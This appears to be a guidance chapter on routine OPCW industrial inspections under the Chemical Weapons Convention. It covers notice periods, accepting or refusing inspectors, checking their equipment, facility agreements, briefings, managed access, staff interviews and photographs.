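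Notice generally gets longer as the risk of the chemicals declines, in line with what the Indian manual calls a "hierarchy of risks". Giving ordinary plants more time is also practical, because an OCPF may never have received inspectors and has to find staff who can explain the plant, while Schedule 1 facilities have a facility agreement and should know what to expect. But each notice period applies to a whole category, so a Schedule 2 site gets 48 hours even if its risk is high. Inspectors there assess the toxicity of the chemicals and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons, and the OPCW uses the results to decide how often to return.

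How much a violator could hide depends on the type of violation, and notice is most useful for removing things that should not be there. In 48 hours, a company could move a few drums of an illegal chemical, take papers out of an office and probably flush a reactor, since plants that switch between products clean their vessels anyway. In 120 hours, it could also dismantle some equipment and rehearse staff in a false explanation. It would have more trouble hiding permanent features, such as unusual air filtration, and residues in drains and waste tanks. According to British guidance for Schedule 2 companies, inspectors commonly ask about special safety features, toxic gas detectors, waste treatment, and the medicines held on site. A violator would have to make all of these consistent with its false explanation.

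Advance notice is less useful to a violator who has to account for missing material. If a company has diverted five tonnes of thiodiglycol, it has to find another five tonnes or invent a use for the missing ones in its records. The false entries would have to agree with three years of purchase, production, sales and waste records, some of which other companies or governments also hold. A well-organized violator would have prepared the false entries long before the notice, so shortening the notice period would not help much against it.

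The notice periods are therefore poorly suited to what inspectors have to detect. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs get five days' notice, even though inspectors there look especially for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, which a violator could try to remove. Schedule 2 sites, where inspectors also check for diversion, get only two days. The longer notice for OCPFs is easier to justify as a way to limit the burden on thousands of ordinary companies than as a way to catch violations. It also makes a clean inspection of a versatile plant weaker evidence about what the plant was doing a week earlier.

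An honest company can raise suspicion by tidying up before inspectors arrive. Inspectors examine records up to the date of the visit, so they may notice that a plant shut down a unit or sent away waste the day after the notice arrived. In their first call, escorts should advise the company to continue normal operations and to keep a dated note of any cleaning, maintenance or shipments it cannot postpone.

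## Accepting inspectors and checking their equipment

A state that wants to refuse an inspector must do so before its escorts meet the team at the airport, usually when the OPCW first proposes that person. Escorts can still exclude equipment on the day it arrives if it does not match its approved description or lacks the OPCW's authentication.

### How a state refuses an inspector

Inspectors and inspection assistants may carry out verification in a state only if that state has accepted them. Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the Secretariat sends every member state the name, nationality, rank, qualifications and experience of each person it proposes. The state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it. A refusal must be in writing but need not include a reason. Anyone the state does not refuse in time counts as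 accepted.

If a state refuses an inspector, the refusal covers all the territory under its jurisdiction or control. The Secretariat proposes more names if it needs them. If one state's plant is on another state's territory, both states must accept the inspectors.

The national authority should pass the list to its security service on the day it arrives, because the inspectors' visas are due within the same 30 days. States repeat this work whenever the OPCW recruits inspectors. Fourteen joined in 2019, according to the OPCW (2020), so its 193 member states had about 2,700 decisions to make, even if many of them let the deadline pass. A state can also delay a new inspector without refusing anyone, because the 30 days start only when it acknowledges the list. It must do so "immediately", which is a looser deadline than the one hour it gets to acknowledge an inspection notice.

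A state may also object to someone it has already accepted. The objection takes effect 30 days after the OPCW receives it. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone named to the inspection team.

For example, if the OPCW receives a state's objection to an inspector on 1 March, the objection takes effect on 31 March. The OPCW can still notify the state on 10 March that the same inspector will carry out an inspection on 15 March, and the state has to admit them. The rules are less clear about an inspection that starts on 29 March and continues into April, so the OPCW would be wise to send someone else.

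The ban on late objections matters because the notice tells the state who is coming. Without the ban, a company with something to hide could ask its government to object to the team's only analytical chemist. The OPCW would have to send a weaker team or find a replacement, and at a Schedule 2 site it might have only 48 hours to do so. Repeated objections could delay an inspection indefinitely. If a security service learns something worrying about an inspector after the notice arrives, the state can still watch that person closely, protect unrelated secrets at the plant and object to the inspector's participation in future visits.

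The Convention also requires each state to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them, but it doesn't set a number. If the Director-General believes that refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the OPCW's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. He doesn't have to prove that the state meant to obstruct inspections. But he can't overrule a refusal, so the remedy depends on pressure from other governments.

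### Refusals in practice

The UK government tells companies that it has accepted every inspector who takes part in a British inspection. The United States has refused whole nationalities. In 1998 the defense publisher Jane's reported that Washington had struck Cubans and Iranians off the list of inspectors for its chemical weapons facilities (*Cuban, Iranian inspectors banned by USA*, archived by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq). The United States had no diplomatic relations with either country and considered both "terrorist states". A refusal covers a state's whole territory, so the same people could not have inspected an American chemical plant either.

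It is hard to tell how common such refusals are, because the rules on designation do not require the OPCW to publish them. States need not explain them, even to the OPCW. The effect of refusals on staffing is also hard to measure, but it probably depends more on the inspectors' skills than on their number. The OPCW had about 126 inspectors and assistants at the time of the Jane's report, so losing a few general inspectors for one country would have been manageable. Losing specialists is more serious. Suppose ten inspectors can operate a particular instrument, one state refuses three of them, and five others are traveling or on leave. That leaves two, the number the OPCW usually adds to a team for sampling in the UK. If one of them falls ill, the OPCW may have to postpone the visit.

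Refusals also make training less useful, because an inspector whom several states refuse needs the same training as one who can work everywhere but can use it in fewer states. In 2019 the OPCW coordinated or delivered 1,832 training days for inspectors and other staff.

A state can also block an inspector by withholding a visa. AFP's *Syria must admit chemical weapons inspectors* (October 2021) reported that Syria had refused one to a member of a team due in Damascus that month. The Director-General said that the OPCW was not sending the team because of the refusal, according to MENA Affairs' *Assad regime repeatedly denies visa to OPCW weapons inspector*. The case shows that one refused visa can stop a whole team, although this was not an industrial inspection. Sending the rest of the team would have let Syria decide who could take part.

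### Whether to refuse a whole nationality

The main argument for refusing inspectors of a particular nationality is the risk of espionage. An experienced process chemist can learn a lot from the layout of a plant, and a check on departure can't remove what they remember. A hostile government might pressure one of its citizens to pass that knowledge on. An incident involving an inspector would also be harder to settle if the two countries have no diplomatic relations. Some governments might not have agreed to inspections without the right to keep out people from hostile states.

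Host countries have good reason to judge inspectors individually rather than by nationality. Inspectors work for the OPCW, not their governments, and escorts can watch everything they do. Nationality is also weak evidence of loyalty, since an intelligence service can recruit foreigners. This does not rule out refusing an inspector on specific evidence.

Refusing all inspectors of one nationality also discriminates against people who have done nothing wrong, and it may make inspections less credible to the excluded country. An Asian diplomat told Jane's that the United States was using a right it denied to Iraq, which was then demanding a say in who served on United Nations inspection teams. Fifteen of the 28 arms inspectors on one team in Iraq were American or British, and Iraq accused one American inspector of spying. The comparison is imperfect, because the Security Council had imposed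 inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, whereas the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had agreed that any of them could refuse inspectors. Even so, a government that excludes inspectors because of their nationality will find it harder to object when other governments exclude its citizens.

A national authority that wants to preserve both security and goodwill should therefore refuse individual inspectors rather than whole nationalities, keep a private record of its reasons, and review old refusals when the OPCW sends a new list. If it does refuse a whole nationality, it should check that enough inspectors remain in each specialty.

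### What inspectors may bring

Inspectors may bring the types of equipment on a list approved by the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the members. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) has 93 entries, from satellite telephones and X-ray equipment to duct tape. The Secretariat first asked for approval of sun hats in 1999, but they were not on the list until 2010.

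The list mostly names types of equipment, while the Secretariat tells states which models it has bought. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) includes particular laptops, cameras, tablets and encrypted memory sticks, with the date from which inspectors could use each one. One laptop became available in March 1999, only four days after the Secretariat told states about it. States now normally get about a month's notice. In the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (23 April 2025), the Director-General gave them 30 days to examine new satellite trackers, a satellite telephone and other items. He also listed an X-ray system again because its supplier had changed.

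If the OPCW denies a state the chance to examine an item, the state may ban that item from its territory. A state that ignores an invitation to examine the item has not been denied that chance, so it cannot ban the item because it was unprepared. Before an inspection is due, the technical adviser should examine anything that records or transmits data, since there will be little time at the airport.

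### The check at the airport

The Secretariat keeps custody of the equipment, calibrates it, and attaches documents and devices showing that the equipment is approved. The documents describe each item, its specifications, and how the Secretariat calibrated and approved it. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997), the host state may check every item, including its software, while the inspectors watch.

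In its training manual, India's National Authority tells escorts to check that the seals on each container are intact and that serial numbers match the Secretariat's information. In the UK, the technical adviser and an inspector break the seals on the inspection team's bags, compare the contents with the mandate and the approved list, and may reseal the bags for the journey. If the inspectors plan to take samples, the equipment goes straight to the plant and the escorts check it there.

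Escorts may also test equipment, for example by repeating the Secretariat's calibration. They may not damage it, interfere with its functions or change the stored data it needs to work properly. If the inspection team's leader thinks a test would do any of these things, the leader must tell the escorts, who must take any suggestion about the method into account. The inspectors record in the inspection report any exclusion, the reasons for it and any discussion of how to conduct the check.

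If the drive to the plant takes eight of the 12 hours allowed, the escorts have four hours left for the equipment, the mandate and border formalities. They should check computers, cameras, telephones and memory sticks first and protective clothing last.

Escorts may exclude an item that does not match its approved description or has no authentication. An excluded item stays at the airport under joint control or a joint seal, and the inspectors collect it when they leave. If an item passes, the state cannot stop a routine inspection team from bringing it onto the site.

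The state may still limit how inspectors use the equipment on site, for safety or confidentiality. For example, a plant with flammable vapor may not allow an ordinary camera near its reactors, and the inspectors and escorts would have to find another way to establish what a photograph would have shown. Under the OPCW's *The Use of Approved Equipment During On-Site Inspections* (1997), the two sides in a challenge inspection with managed access negotiate which devices the inspectors may use, where, how and for how long.

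### The check before departure

When the inspectors finish, the escorts need to know what information the inspectors are taking with them. The OPCW's *Measures in Relation to Approved Equipment Following Completion of Inspection Activities* (1997) entitles the inspected state to an identical copy of everything the inspectors recorded. System software is exempt if the Secretariat has sealed and certified it and inspectors cannot write to the medium that holds it.

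If the escorts have reason to believe that a device holds information unrelated to the inspection, they can ask the inspectors to remove that information while the escorts watch. The inspectors first copy the relevant data to a medium that both sides accept. If the inspectors cannot clean the device, the two sides can agree to send it under joint seal to The Hague, where a representative of the state may watch the Secretariat clean it. In exceptional cases the state may keep a part, such as a hard drive, or the whole device. It must then supply an identical replacement or pay the full cost no later than seven days after the team leaves the country. The same rules cover physical traces, such as chemical residue on a tool that could reveal an unrelated process.

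British escorts check that the inspectors have erased all their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents or information without the plant's full consent. Data could also remain on other devices, so escorts should list every camera card, memory stick and telephone by serial number on arrival and check them against the list on departure. They should also finish copying relevant data before anyone erases a drive, or the inspectors may lose evidence that the company needs to show its compliance.

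At the airport, the state may check the equipment's identity again. If the state has shown, rather than merely suspected, that someone modified or misused a device, the escorts and the inspection team's leader try to settle the matter. If they cannot, the device stays at the airport under joint control or seal until they resolve the matter with a representative of the Secretariat.

### What a seal cannot prove

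The host fears that a device contains a hidden recorder, while the OPCW fears that the host will tamper with one to falsify results or read the inspectors' notes. A thorough search for a recorder also gives the host a good opportunity to tamper, so each side needs to watch the other.

| Fear | Main safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A device secretly records or transmits | The host examines the model in advance and checks the item on arrival | A non-destructive check may miss a hidden component |
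| Unrelated information leaves the site | The host receives copies and watches inspectors remove the data | The host can check only the storage it knows about |
| The host alters a device during its check | Inspectors watch throughout | Inspectors may not recognize a subtle change |
| Someone opens equipment overnight | Inspectors lock and seal their room | An intruder might copy or replace the seal |

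An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since it was sealed. It does not show what was inside at the time or whether the software works as described, and a device in a sealed bag can still transmit. A serial number has a similar limit, because a device can keep its number after its contents change.

The inspectors could bring less equipment by borrowing the plant's, which the state must provide on request as far as it can. This would ease the host's fear of a hidden recorder, but the inspectors would then depend on instruments that the inspected company controls. National law can discourage tampering with equipment that inspectors leave in place. For example, Australia's act on chemical weapons makes it an offense to interfere with monitoring equipment (Australian Government, 1994).

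Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. By 2016, the OPCW had three encryption devices from the Swiss company Crypto AG on its list. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA had secretly owned the company for decades, for much of that time with West German intelligence, and had rigged machines it sold to foreign governments. This does not show that anyone rigged the OPCW's devices, but if the manufacturer had, checking the seals and serial numbers would not have revealed it.

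## Facility agreements, site briefings and inspection plans

When the inspectors and their equipment reach the plant, the two sides still have to settle where the inspectors will go, which records they will read and in what order. A facility agreement may already cover some of this. The company's opening briefing and the inspectors' plan deal with the rest.

### Which sites need a facility agreement

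A facility agreement is between the inspected state and the OPCW. The company is not a party, although the agreement governs inspections on its premises.

Every Schedule 1 facility must have a facility agreement. According to BIS, a new facility in the United States needs one before making more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 sites get an agreement by default, but under the US rules the company and the OPCW can decide together that it isn't needed, so a company that wants one can insist on it. Agreements are optional at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, and the US host team seeks one only if the company asks.

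It is hard to find out how many agreements are in force, or how often Schedule 2 sites do without one. The OPCW's industry statistics for 2024 cover sites and inspections, not agreements. Schedule 1 facilities and Schedule 2 sites, the only ones the requirement could cover, made up only about 5 percent of the sites open to inspection but received about a quarter of that year's industry inspections. At most of the other inspections, the escorts probably had no agreement to work from.

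### What the model agreements contain

In November 1998, the Conference of the States Parties adopted a model text for each of the two types of site. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) has 15 short sections of mostly standard text and 11 attachments where the two sides fill in the details of the site.

| Subject | What the two sides fill in |
|---|---|
| Access | The areas inspectors may enter, and how much they will do there |
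| Sampling | Agreed sampling points, preferably ones the operator already uses, and the procedures for taking and analyzing samples |
| Records | The documents the company will routinely provide |
| Confidential papers | Their classification, where they stay on site, and how anything may leave |
| Equipment | Any limits on a device, the reason, and another way to meet the inspectors' need |
| Frequency and intensity | How often inspectors will come, for how long and in what numbers |
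| Practical arrangements | Working hours, holidays, meals, interpreters and who pays |

Inspectors concentrate on the declared Schedule 2 plants, but they can ask to see parts of the site that are not on the list of areas. The state must grant access in line with its duty to clear up ambiguities. The Convention prevails over the agreement where the two conflict, so a company can't use an attachment to take away inspectors' rights under the Convention.

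The model agreement suggests keeping confidential papers in a "dual control container", which neither side could open without the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that inspectors may ask to put copies of certain documents in a locked box that stays at the plant for future inspection teams. A later team can then compare new records with old ones without taking any of them to The Hague.

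The OPCW sets the frequency of inspections based on its own assessment of the site's risk, and can change it without the state's consent. The length of the visit is an estimate for planning, so a company whose agreement lists "two days" should still be ready for the full 96 hours. The practical arrangements state how many groups the inspectors may form, which helps escorts plan how many people they need. Each group must have at least two inspectors, so a team needs at least four to split up.

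The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) adds provisions for instruments that stay at the facility and monitor it between inspections. The two sides agree where to install them and how to prevent tampering, and the OPCW can send people to work on them. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors may also attach markers to equipment and containers to help check the inventory, but must remove the markers at the end of the visit. The US government does not expect monitoring instruments at the facilities that BIS regulates.

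### The company's part in US negotiations

In the United States, the advance team helps the company write a preliminary draft of the facility agreement before the inspectors arrive. The host team and the inspectors negotiate a fuller draft during the first inspection, and officials then settle the final text with the OPCW in The Hague.

BIS must notify the company before this work begins. The company can then help officials prepare for the negotiations, observe them as far as practicable, and comment on the final agreement before BIS approves it. BIS generally consults the company on the contents and considers its views, but doesn't have to adopt them. A government that wants to finish quickly might accept a sampling point the company dislikes. The company should therefore give BIS its objections in writing, with an alternative for each, before the talks move to The Hague.

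At a first Schedule 2 inspection, the inspectors have 96 hours to check three years of declarations, assess the site's risk and negotiate the draft facility agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handbook helps companies decide which attachments to prepare in advance, and marks those on health and safety and on site access as critical. It also lists attachments on interviews and photography, which the OPCW's model for Schedule 2 sites does not have. The handbook refers readers to US versions of the model agreements in two supplements to the regulations, but the current regulations contain only a supplement on notice, duration and frequency. A company should ask BIS for the text it now uses.

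### A detailed agreement or none

The main advantage of a detailed agreement is that the company can settle sensitive questions when it has time to consult its engineers and lawyers. The agreement also records those decisions, so they aren't lost when staff leave between inspections.

The main drawback of facility agreements is that they become outdated as plants change. Amending the standard sections requires approval by the OPCW's Executive Council and signature by both parties, just as the original agreement did. Most attachments are easier to change, because authorized representatives of the state and the OPCW can agree on a modification at any time. It takes effect after four weeks unless one side withdraws its consent. The state can update working hours and the list of equipment it offers to lend without the OPCW's agreement.

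Even four weeks is too long to resolve a dispute that arises during an inspection. If the company has moved a sampling point since the last visit and nobody has updated the attachment, the escorts and inspectors will have to settle the matter on site, as they would without an agreement. They may also lose time working out why the plant doesn't match the document.

At sites without a facility agreement, the Verification Annex still sets the time limits and basic rights of access. Disputes are about details, such as which sales records the inspectors need or whether they can use a particular device near a reactor. An escort team leader can usually settle these at a simple plant with few secrets. This is harder when only the company's head office can approve access to a sensitive process, especially after office hours.

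An agreement is therefore most useful at a stable plant that has valuable secrets close to its declared process. A contract manufacturer that rebuilds its equipment every few months would have to keep revising the attachments, and may be better off without an agreement. It can still fill in the model agreement's attachments for its own use. They would not bind the inspectors, but the escorts would arrive with a list of records, a map of possible sampling points and an alternative for each piece of equipment the plant can't allow.

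Companies should keep secrets out of the agreement itself. It needs the Executive Council's approval, so officials from other governments may read it.

### The briefing before the inspection

With or without a facility agreement, company staff brief the inspectors as soon as they arrive. The briefing can last up to three hours, though the UK government says one hour is usually enough. Briefing time does not count toward the 24 or 96 hours allowed for the inspection.

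Under section 716.4(c) of the US rules, the briefing must cover:

- health and safety, including alarms;
- the site's declared activities, business and manufacturing operations;
- its physical layout;
- the boundaries of the declared facility;
- all scheduled chemicals on site, declared or not;
- a block diagram or simplified diagram of the process;
- the plants and units used for declared operations;
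- administration and logistics;
- corrections to the declaration.

The company may also introduce its staff, describe its management and history, raise concerns about confidential information, say where it keeps its records, and present a draft facility agreement or a proposed inspection plan. The older Bureau of Industry and Security handbook lists corrections to the declaration as optional, so a company that follows only the handbook could leave out something the rules now require. Although the US rules don't require a company to raise confidentiality, one with secrets to protect should always do so, because an escort can arrange limits on access much more easily before the inspectors are at the door.

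The British guide says that a thorough and accurate briefing could help inspectors finish sooner. They arrive knowing little about the plant, because declarations don't describe its layout or manufacturing processes. If the company doesn't explain what a building is for, the inspectors have to find out, and an evasive answer gives them a reason to look more closely. The guide has no figures comparing inspections after good and bad briefings, and a government that wants companies to cooperate has reason to stress the benefits, but the explanation is plausible, particularly at large sites.

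A company can be candid without disclosing the details of its process. The US handbook advises against diagrams that show flow rates, operating conditions or yields. It also recommends keeping the declared area as small as possible, since a larger area gives inspectors more access and leads to irrelevant questions. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* says companies should show with official documents that their boundary fits the legal definition of a plant site, which depends mainly on who controls operations. If a company draws the boundary around one building when the same managers run the building next door, it will probably spend the time it hoped to save on justifying that boundary.

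### Two briefings at the same plant

Suppose a company uses about 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make a dye additive. Its site has a declared plant, a second plant that closed in 2023, a warehouse, and a small building where engineers are testing a confidential pigment process. The declared plant has toxic gas detectors because it stores ammonia. While preparing for the inspection, staff discover that they left a three-tonne batch out of last year's consumption figure.

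In a bad briefing, the sales director speaks for two hours and 45 minutes, mostly about the company's history and customers. His map covers only the declared plant and the warehouse. To impress the inspectors, he shows a detailed piping diagram with flow rates and yields. He doesn't mention the detectors or the missing batch, hoping nobody will ask.

The inspectors then see two buildings that are not on the map. They ask to enter both, but the company refuses to open the pigment building because its contents are secret. While the escorts try to arrange access, the inspectors reviewing records find the three-tonne difference and ask for every batch sheet from that year. The company has made its honest activities look suspicious and revealed its yields, which the inspectors did not need to know.

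In a good briefing, the plant manager takes 50 minutes. She begins with the alarms and exits, then shows all four buildings on a map. She uses a simple block diagram to trace thiodiglycol from delivery to the finished additive. She explains the ammonia detectors, reports the missing batch and hands over its production record. She offers to open the closed plant so the inspectors can see the disconnected vessels. For the pigment building, she says that the recipe and control settings are confidential. She proposes to show the equipment with the screens off and provide a list of the chemicals inside.

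The inspectors will still check the batch and record the error in the declaration. They may also want to see more of the pigment building than she has offered. But the escorts can start discussing that request on the first morning, with an alternative already proposed.

A company making illegal chemicals could give an equally polished briefing, so inspectors have to check the manager's claims and should choose for themselves which vessels and records to examine. A good briefing still saves them time, because they learn from it where to look.

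### The orientation tour

After the briefing, the inspectors may ask for a short tour to learn their way around, which American officials call a "windshield" tour. The tour is voluntary, and the OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 2 sites limits it to two hours. The model for Schedule 1 facilities sets no limit. Under both models, the inspection period starts as soon as the briefing ends, unless the two sides agree otherwise. If the same practice applies at an OCPF, a two-hour tour uses two of the 24 hours available, so inspectors at a small plant may prefer to go straight to work.

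BIS recommends that the tour include every part of the declared site, with an explanation of each building, and that the company and host team plan a route that avoids sensitive areas and information. They can usually do both by choosing where to stop and from which side to approach. At the dye plant, the tour could pass the front of the pigment building while the manager explains its purpose, and avoid the side where an open loading door exposes the equipment. Leaving the building out would only make the inspectors ask about it. An escort should walk the route shortly before the inspectors arrive, since deliveries or maintenance may have exposed something that was hidden when the company planned the tour.

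### Agreeing on the inspection plan

The inspection plan sets out which areas the inspectors want to see, in what order and roughly when. In the UK, the inspectors present it orally or in writing, then discuss it with the escorts and the company until all three agree. They can change it later, for example if a plant manager is available only on certain days, but the UK government says revisions are very rare. In the United States, the company can propose a plan at the end of its briefing, and the inspectors may use it to refine their own before negotiating with the host team.

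The state has more influence over the timing of the plan than over its content. Under the OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 1 facilities, the inspectors adjust the plan as needed and consult the state on whether it is workable. The Schedule 2 model agreement requires the inspection team's leader to announce each step early enough for the state to arrange access. An escort can say that a reactor will be too hot to approach until the afternoon, but cannot remove it from the plan for that reason.

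Before accepting a plan, the escort team leader should compare it with the mandate and check that each group of inspectors will have an escort and a staff member who can answer questions. The plan should cover sensitive areas early. A company may want to leave its most secret building until the last afternoon, hoping the inspectors will run out of time. If the inspectors then ask for more access than the company expected, the escorts will have only a few hours to find a solution, and the inspectors may record an uncertainty.

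The plan should also schedule negotiations on the draft facility agreement early. The US handbook's suggested plan puts them last, after the preliminary findings, when both teams are tired and may have a flight to catch. At a first Schedule 2 inspection, the host team should ask for an hour on the second day to go through the attachments on access, records and sampling. The company then has at least one night to consult its head office before the inspectors leave.

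## Deciding what inspectors may see, ask and photograph

No inspection plan covers everything the inspectors will ask for. Inside the plant, they may want to open a locked store, question a shift worker or have someone photograph a valve. The escort has to work out whether the mandate covers the request, whether the place is part of a declared plant, whether something less revealing would satisfy the inspectors, and what they will report if the request isn't met.

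### Whether the mandate covers the request

Under paragraph 45 of Part II, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors "unimpeded access" to the site and lets them choose what to inspect. The mandate limits that right, and under paragraph 46 inspectors may request only the information they need for the inspection. Escorts should therefore keep the mandate with them and ask which of its aims each request serves.

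At an OCPF, for example, inspectors might ask who buys the plant's acetic acid. The escort can object, because customers' names don't help inspectors check the declaration or rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. At a Schedule 2 site, the names of the firms that bought thiodiglycol help show that nobody diverted it, so the company should provide them, though it can still withhold the price.

The mandate gives a site less reason to refuse requests to enter buildings, because almost any room that could hold a reactor is relevant to whether someone is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK government tells companies that inspectors typically ask to see pilot plants, disused plants, workshops, first aid rooms, fire stations and security offices. The equipment in a fire station, for example, shows which hazards the site prepares for. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists decontamination equipment, emergency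 shelters and blast protection among the possible signs of Schedule 1 activity. Many plants have these for legitimate reasons, so staff should be ready to explain why.

Inspectors may not operate any equipment themselves. If they need to see a pump running, they ask the plant's representative, who must comply as far as possible. Inspectors must also follow the site's safety rules. The site can have good safety reasons to delay entry or insist on a respirator, but inspectors will not be convinced if they can see staff working in the same room without one.

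Nobody at the plant has the authority to overrule both the escorts and the inspectors. An escort can refuse a request, but the inspectors can call their headquarters in The Hague at any time during the visit. If the two sides still disagree, the inspectors can record the dispute in their report.

### Where the plant site ends

Routine access stops at the boundary of the plant site, which Part I of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex defines as one or more plants under one operational control, together with the infrastructure they share. In the Annex, a plant is a fairly self-contained building or area with one or more units and its own storage, waste handling and similar services. A unit is the set of vessels and other equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.

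Shared infrastructure includes offices, repair shops, the medical center, waste treatment, and research and development laboratories. A company therefore can't bar inspectors from its research laboratory just because it makes nothing for sale there.

Operational control matters more than ownership in setting the boundary of an inspected site. The Convention has no test for operational control, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says the operator is likely to be whoever is responsible for the budget, profits, production planning and decisions. The boundary is typically the fence or property line, but a company with several independent businesses inside one fence can use operational control to draw a smaller boundary.

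Suppose a company owns a fenced complex of four buildings. It runs A and B, and leases C to another firm, which has its own staff and plans its own production. A contractor runs D, which treats everyone's waste. C is outside the company's plant site, even though the company owns it. D's status is less clear, but the US definition of a plant includes common infrastructure whether or not the plant's operator controls it. Inspectors could therefore reasonably ask to follow the waste pipe into D. The company should agree on access with the contractor in advance, since an escort may not be able to arrange it in an afternoon.

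If the inspectors ask to enter C, the escort can say no and show them the lease. If C is a declared site above the threshold, the OPCW can inspect it separately, and a government that suspects a violation there can request a challenge inspection.

### Declared plants and the rest of the site

The type of site determines how much the host may limit what inspectors see in the declared plants, and what happens when inspectors ask to go elsewhere.

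| Type of site | Declared plants | Other parts of the plant site |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Unimpeded access | The state must grant access to clear up ambiguities, following the facility agreement or, if there is none, the managed access rules |
| Schedule 3 | Unimpeded access | The two sides agree on the extent of access to clear up ambiguities |
| OCPF | The state may manage access | The two sides agree on the extent of access to clear up ambiguities |

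Part VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lists areas that an inspection of a Schedule 2 plant may include: the places where the plant stores and prepares raw materials, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the lines leading away from them, the control equipment, and the areas for waste and substandard product. The list is useful when a company worries about inspectors seeing inside a reactor, because it mentions only the "external aspect" of the vessels. But the word "may" means that the list isn't exhaustive.

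At a Schedule 2 site, once inspectors have an ambiguity to clear up, the escort can negotiate how they see other areas but not whether they see them. At an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), Part IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex leaves the extent of access to agreement. The training manual of India's National Authority says the same applies at Schedule 3 sites. Inspectors at these sites have less power to insist, but they can still report that they did not see enough.

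An OPCW fact sheet reproduced in the Indian manual says that inspectors have unimpeded access to a Schedule 1 facility but none to the wider plant site. Access is narrowest for the most dangerous chemicals probably because inspectors at a Schedule 1 facility are checking a known activity in a known place, while at other sites they are looking for something that should not exist and could be in any building. The fact sheet also describes access at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs as unimpeded "within plant site", which is broader than the rule in Part IX. In a dispute, escorts should rely on the annex.

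Only the OCPF rules give the state an express right to manage access to the declared plants themselves. At other sites, the state may still point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, under the Convention's annex on confidentiality. Its escorts can propose ways to protect them at any stage, and the inspectors must consider these proposals but don't have to accept them.

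### Managed access, method by method

The managed access rules come from the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections, and Parts VII and IX apply them to some routine visits. The UK government describes several ways companies can protect information unrelated to the Convention.

The simplest precaution is to remove sensitive papers from offices before the inspectors arrive. Staff should lock them in a cabinet and note what they moved, in case an inspector asks why a shelf is empty. They can't remove the records that support the company's declaration, because the inspectors need those.

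Staff can also shroud equipment, stores and displays. A cloth hides a label or a control panel, but not the size of a vessel or the pipes that run into it. This is often a good compromise, since inspectors can learn more about a vessel's purpose from its pipes, filters and ventilation than from the name of the product. A shroud is less useful if the secret is the shape of the equipment.

Logging off computers and turning off data displays takes minutes and protects recipes, temperatures and flow rates. But operators may need the screens to run a process safely. The company should find out which displays it can turn off during production, and plan to cover the others or turn them away from inspectors.

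The company can limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area, for example to one instead of four, so that fewer people leave knowing what is inside. The inspectors should choose who goes in, because an analytical chemist may miss something that a production engineer would notice. A colleague can wait at the door to discuss any doubts.

The last method is random selective access, in which inspectors examine only a building, a filing cabinet or a set of documents that they choose. The company may edit the chosen documents to protect unrelated secrets. The method works better when a violator needs to use more places. Suppose a site has 20 similar storerooms and the inspectors choose five at random. If one room holds illegal chemicals, the inspectors have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If five rooms hold them, the chance of choosing at least one of those rooms is about 81 percent. In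 both cases the company keeps 15 rooms closed. The inspectors must make their choice on the spot, or a violator could empty the chosen rooms first.

The UK government rightly warns that routine use of these methods arouses suspicion. If half the equipment in a plant is covered with cloth, inspectors have to ask about each piece, and the escort can't easily show that all of it is unrelated.

It is usually better for a company to cover only what is secret and tell the escort beforehand why it has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Covering a single machine does show everyone where the secret is, and covering a few harmless machines as well would disguise it. But the inspectors would then have more to question, and the company would lose some of their goodwill over machines it has no need to hide.

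### Questions to staff

Inspectors ask managers and operators questions throughout a visit. They may also hold formal interviews with anyone who works at the facility, in the presence of the state's representatives. Paragraph 46 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets out what happens if the escort considers a question irrelevant:

1. The escort objects.
2. If the head of the inspection team disagrees, he or she states why the question is relevant.
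3. The inspectors put the question to the state in writing, and the state replies.
4. If the state refuses to answer or to allow an interview, the inspectors may note the refusal, and any explanation, in the part of their report on cooperation.

A written question gives the company time to consult a lawyer or an engineer, and means a shift worker doesn't have to decide alone what is secret. But paragraph 46 sets no deadline for the reply. At an OCPF, where the inspectors have 24 hours, a reply that takes until the next morning may be as unhelpful as a refusal. The escort should agree on a time for the reply when accepting the question.

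Suppose an inspector asks an operator what a reactor made last week. The answer could reveal undeclared production, so the escort should let the operator reply. If the inspector then asks how the company raised its yield, the escort can object, unless the inspectors need the yield to account for a declared chemical. The escort should object to the question, not to the person being interviewed. Inspectors may ask to interview "any facility personnel", so the company can't insist that its press officer answer for everyone.

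The escort's presence protects the company but also makes interviews less likely to uncover a violation. Part II does not provide for private interviews, so an employee who knows about illegal production would have to reveal it in front of officials of the state that may have ordered it. Inspectors therefore have to check what staff tell them against the equipment and the records.

The escort should keep a note of each formal interview. The OPCW's report template for OCPFs, which the UK government reproduces, has columns for the people present, the time, the type of recording and the level of confidentiality. These details are easier to settle on the day of the interview than when everyone is waiting to sign the report.

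### Photographs

Under paragraph 48 of Part II, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to have representatives of the state or the plant take photographs. The inspectors decide whether each picture shows what they asked for. If it doesn't, the host must take another. Each side keeps one copy.

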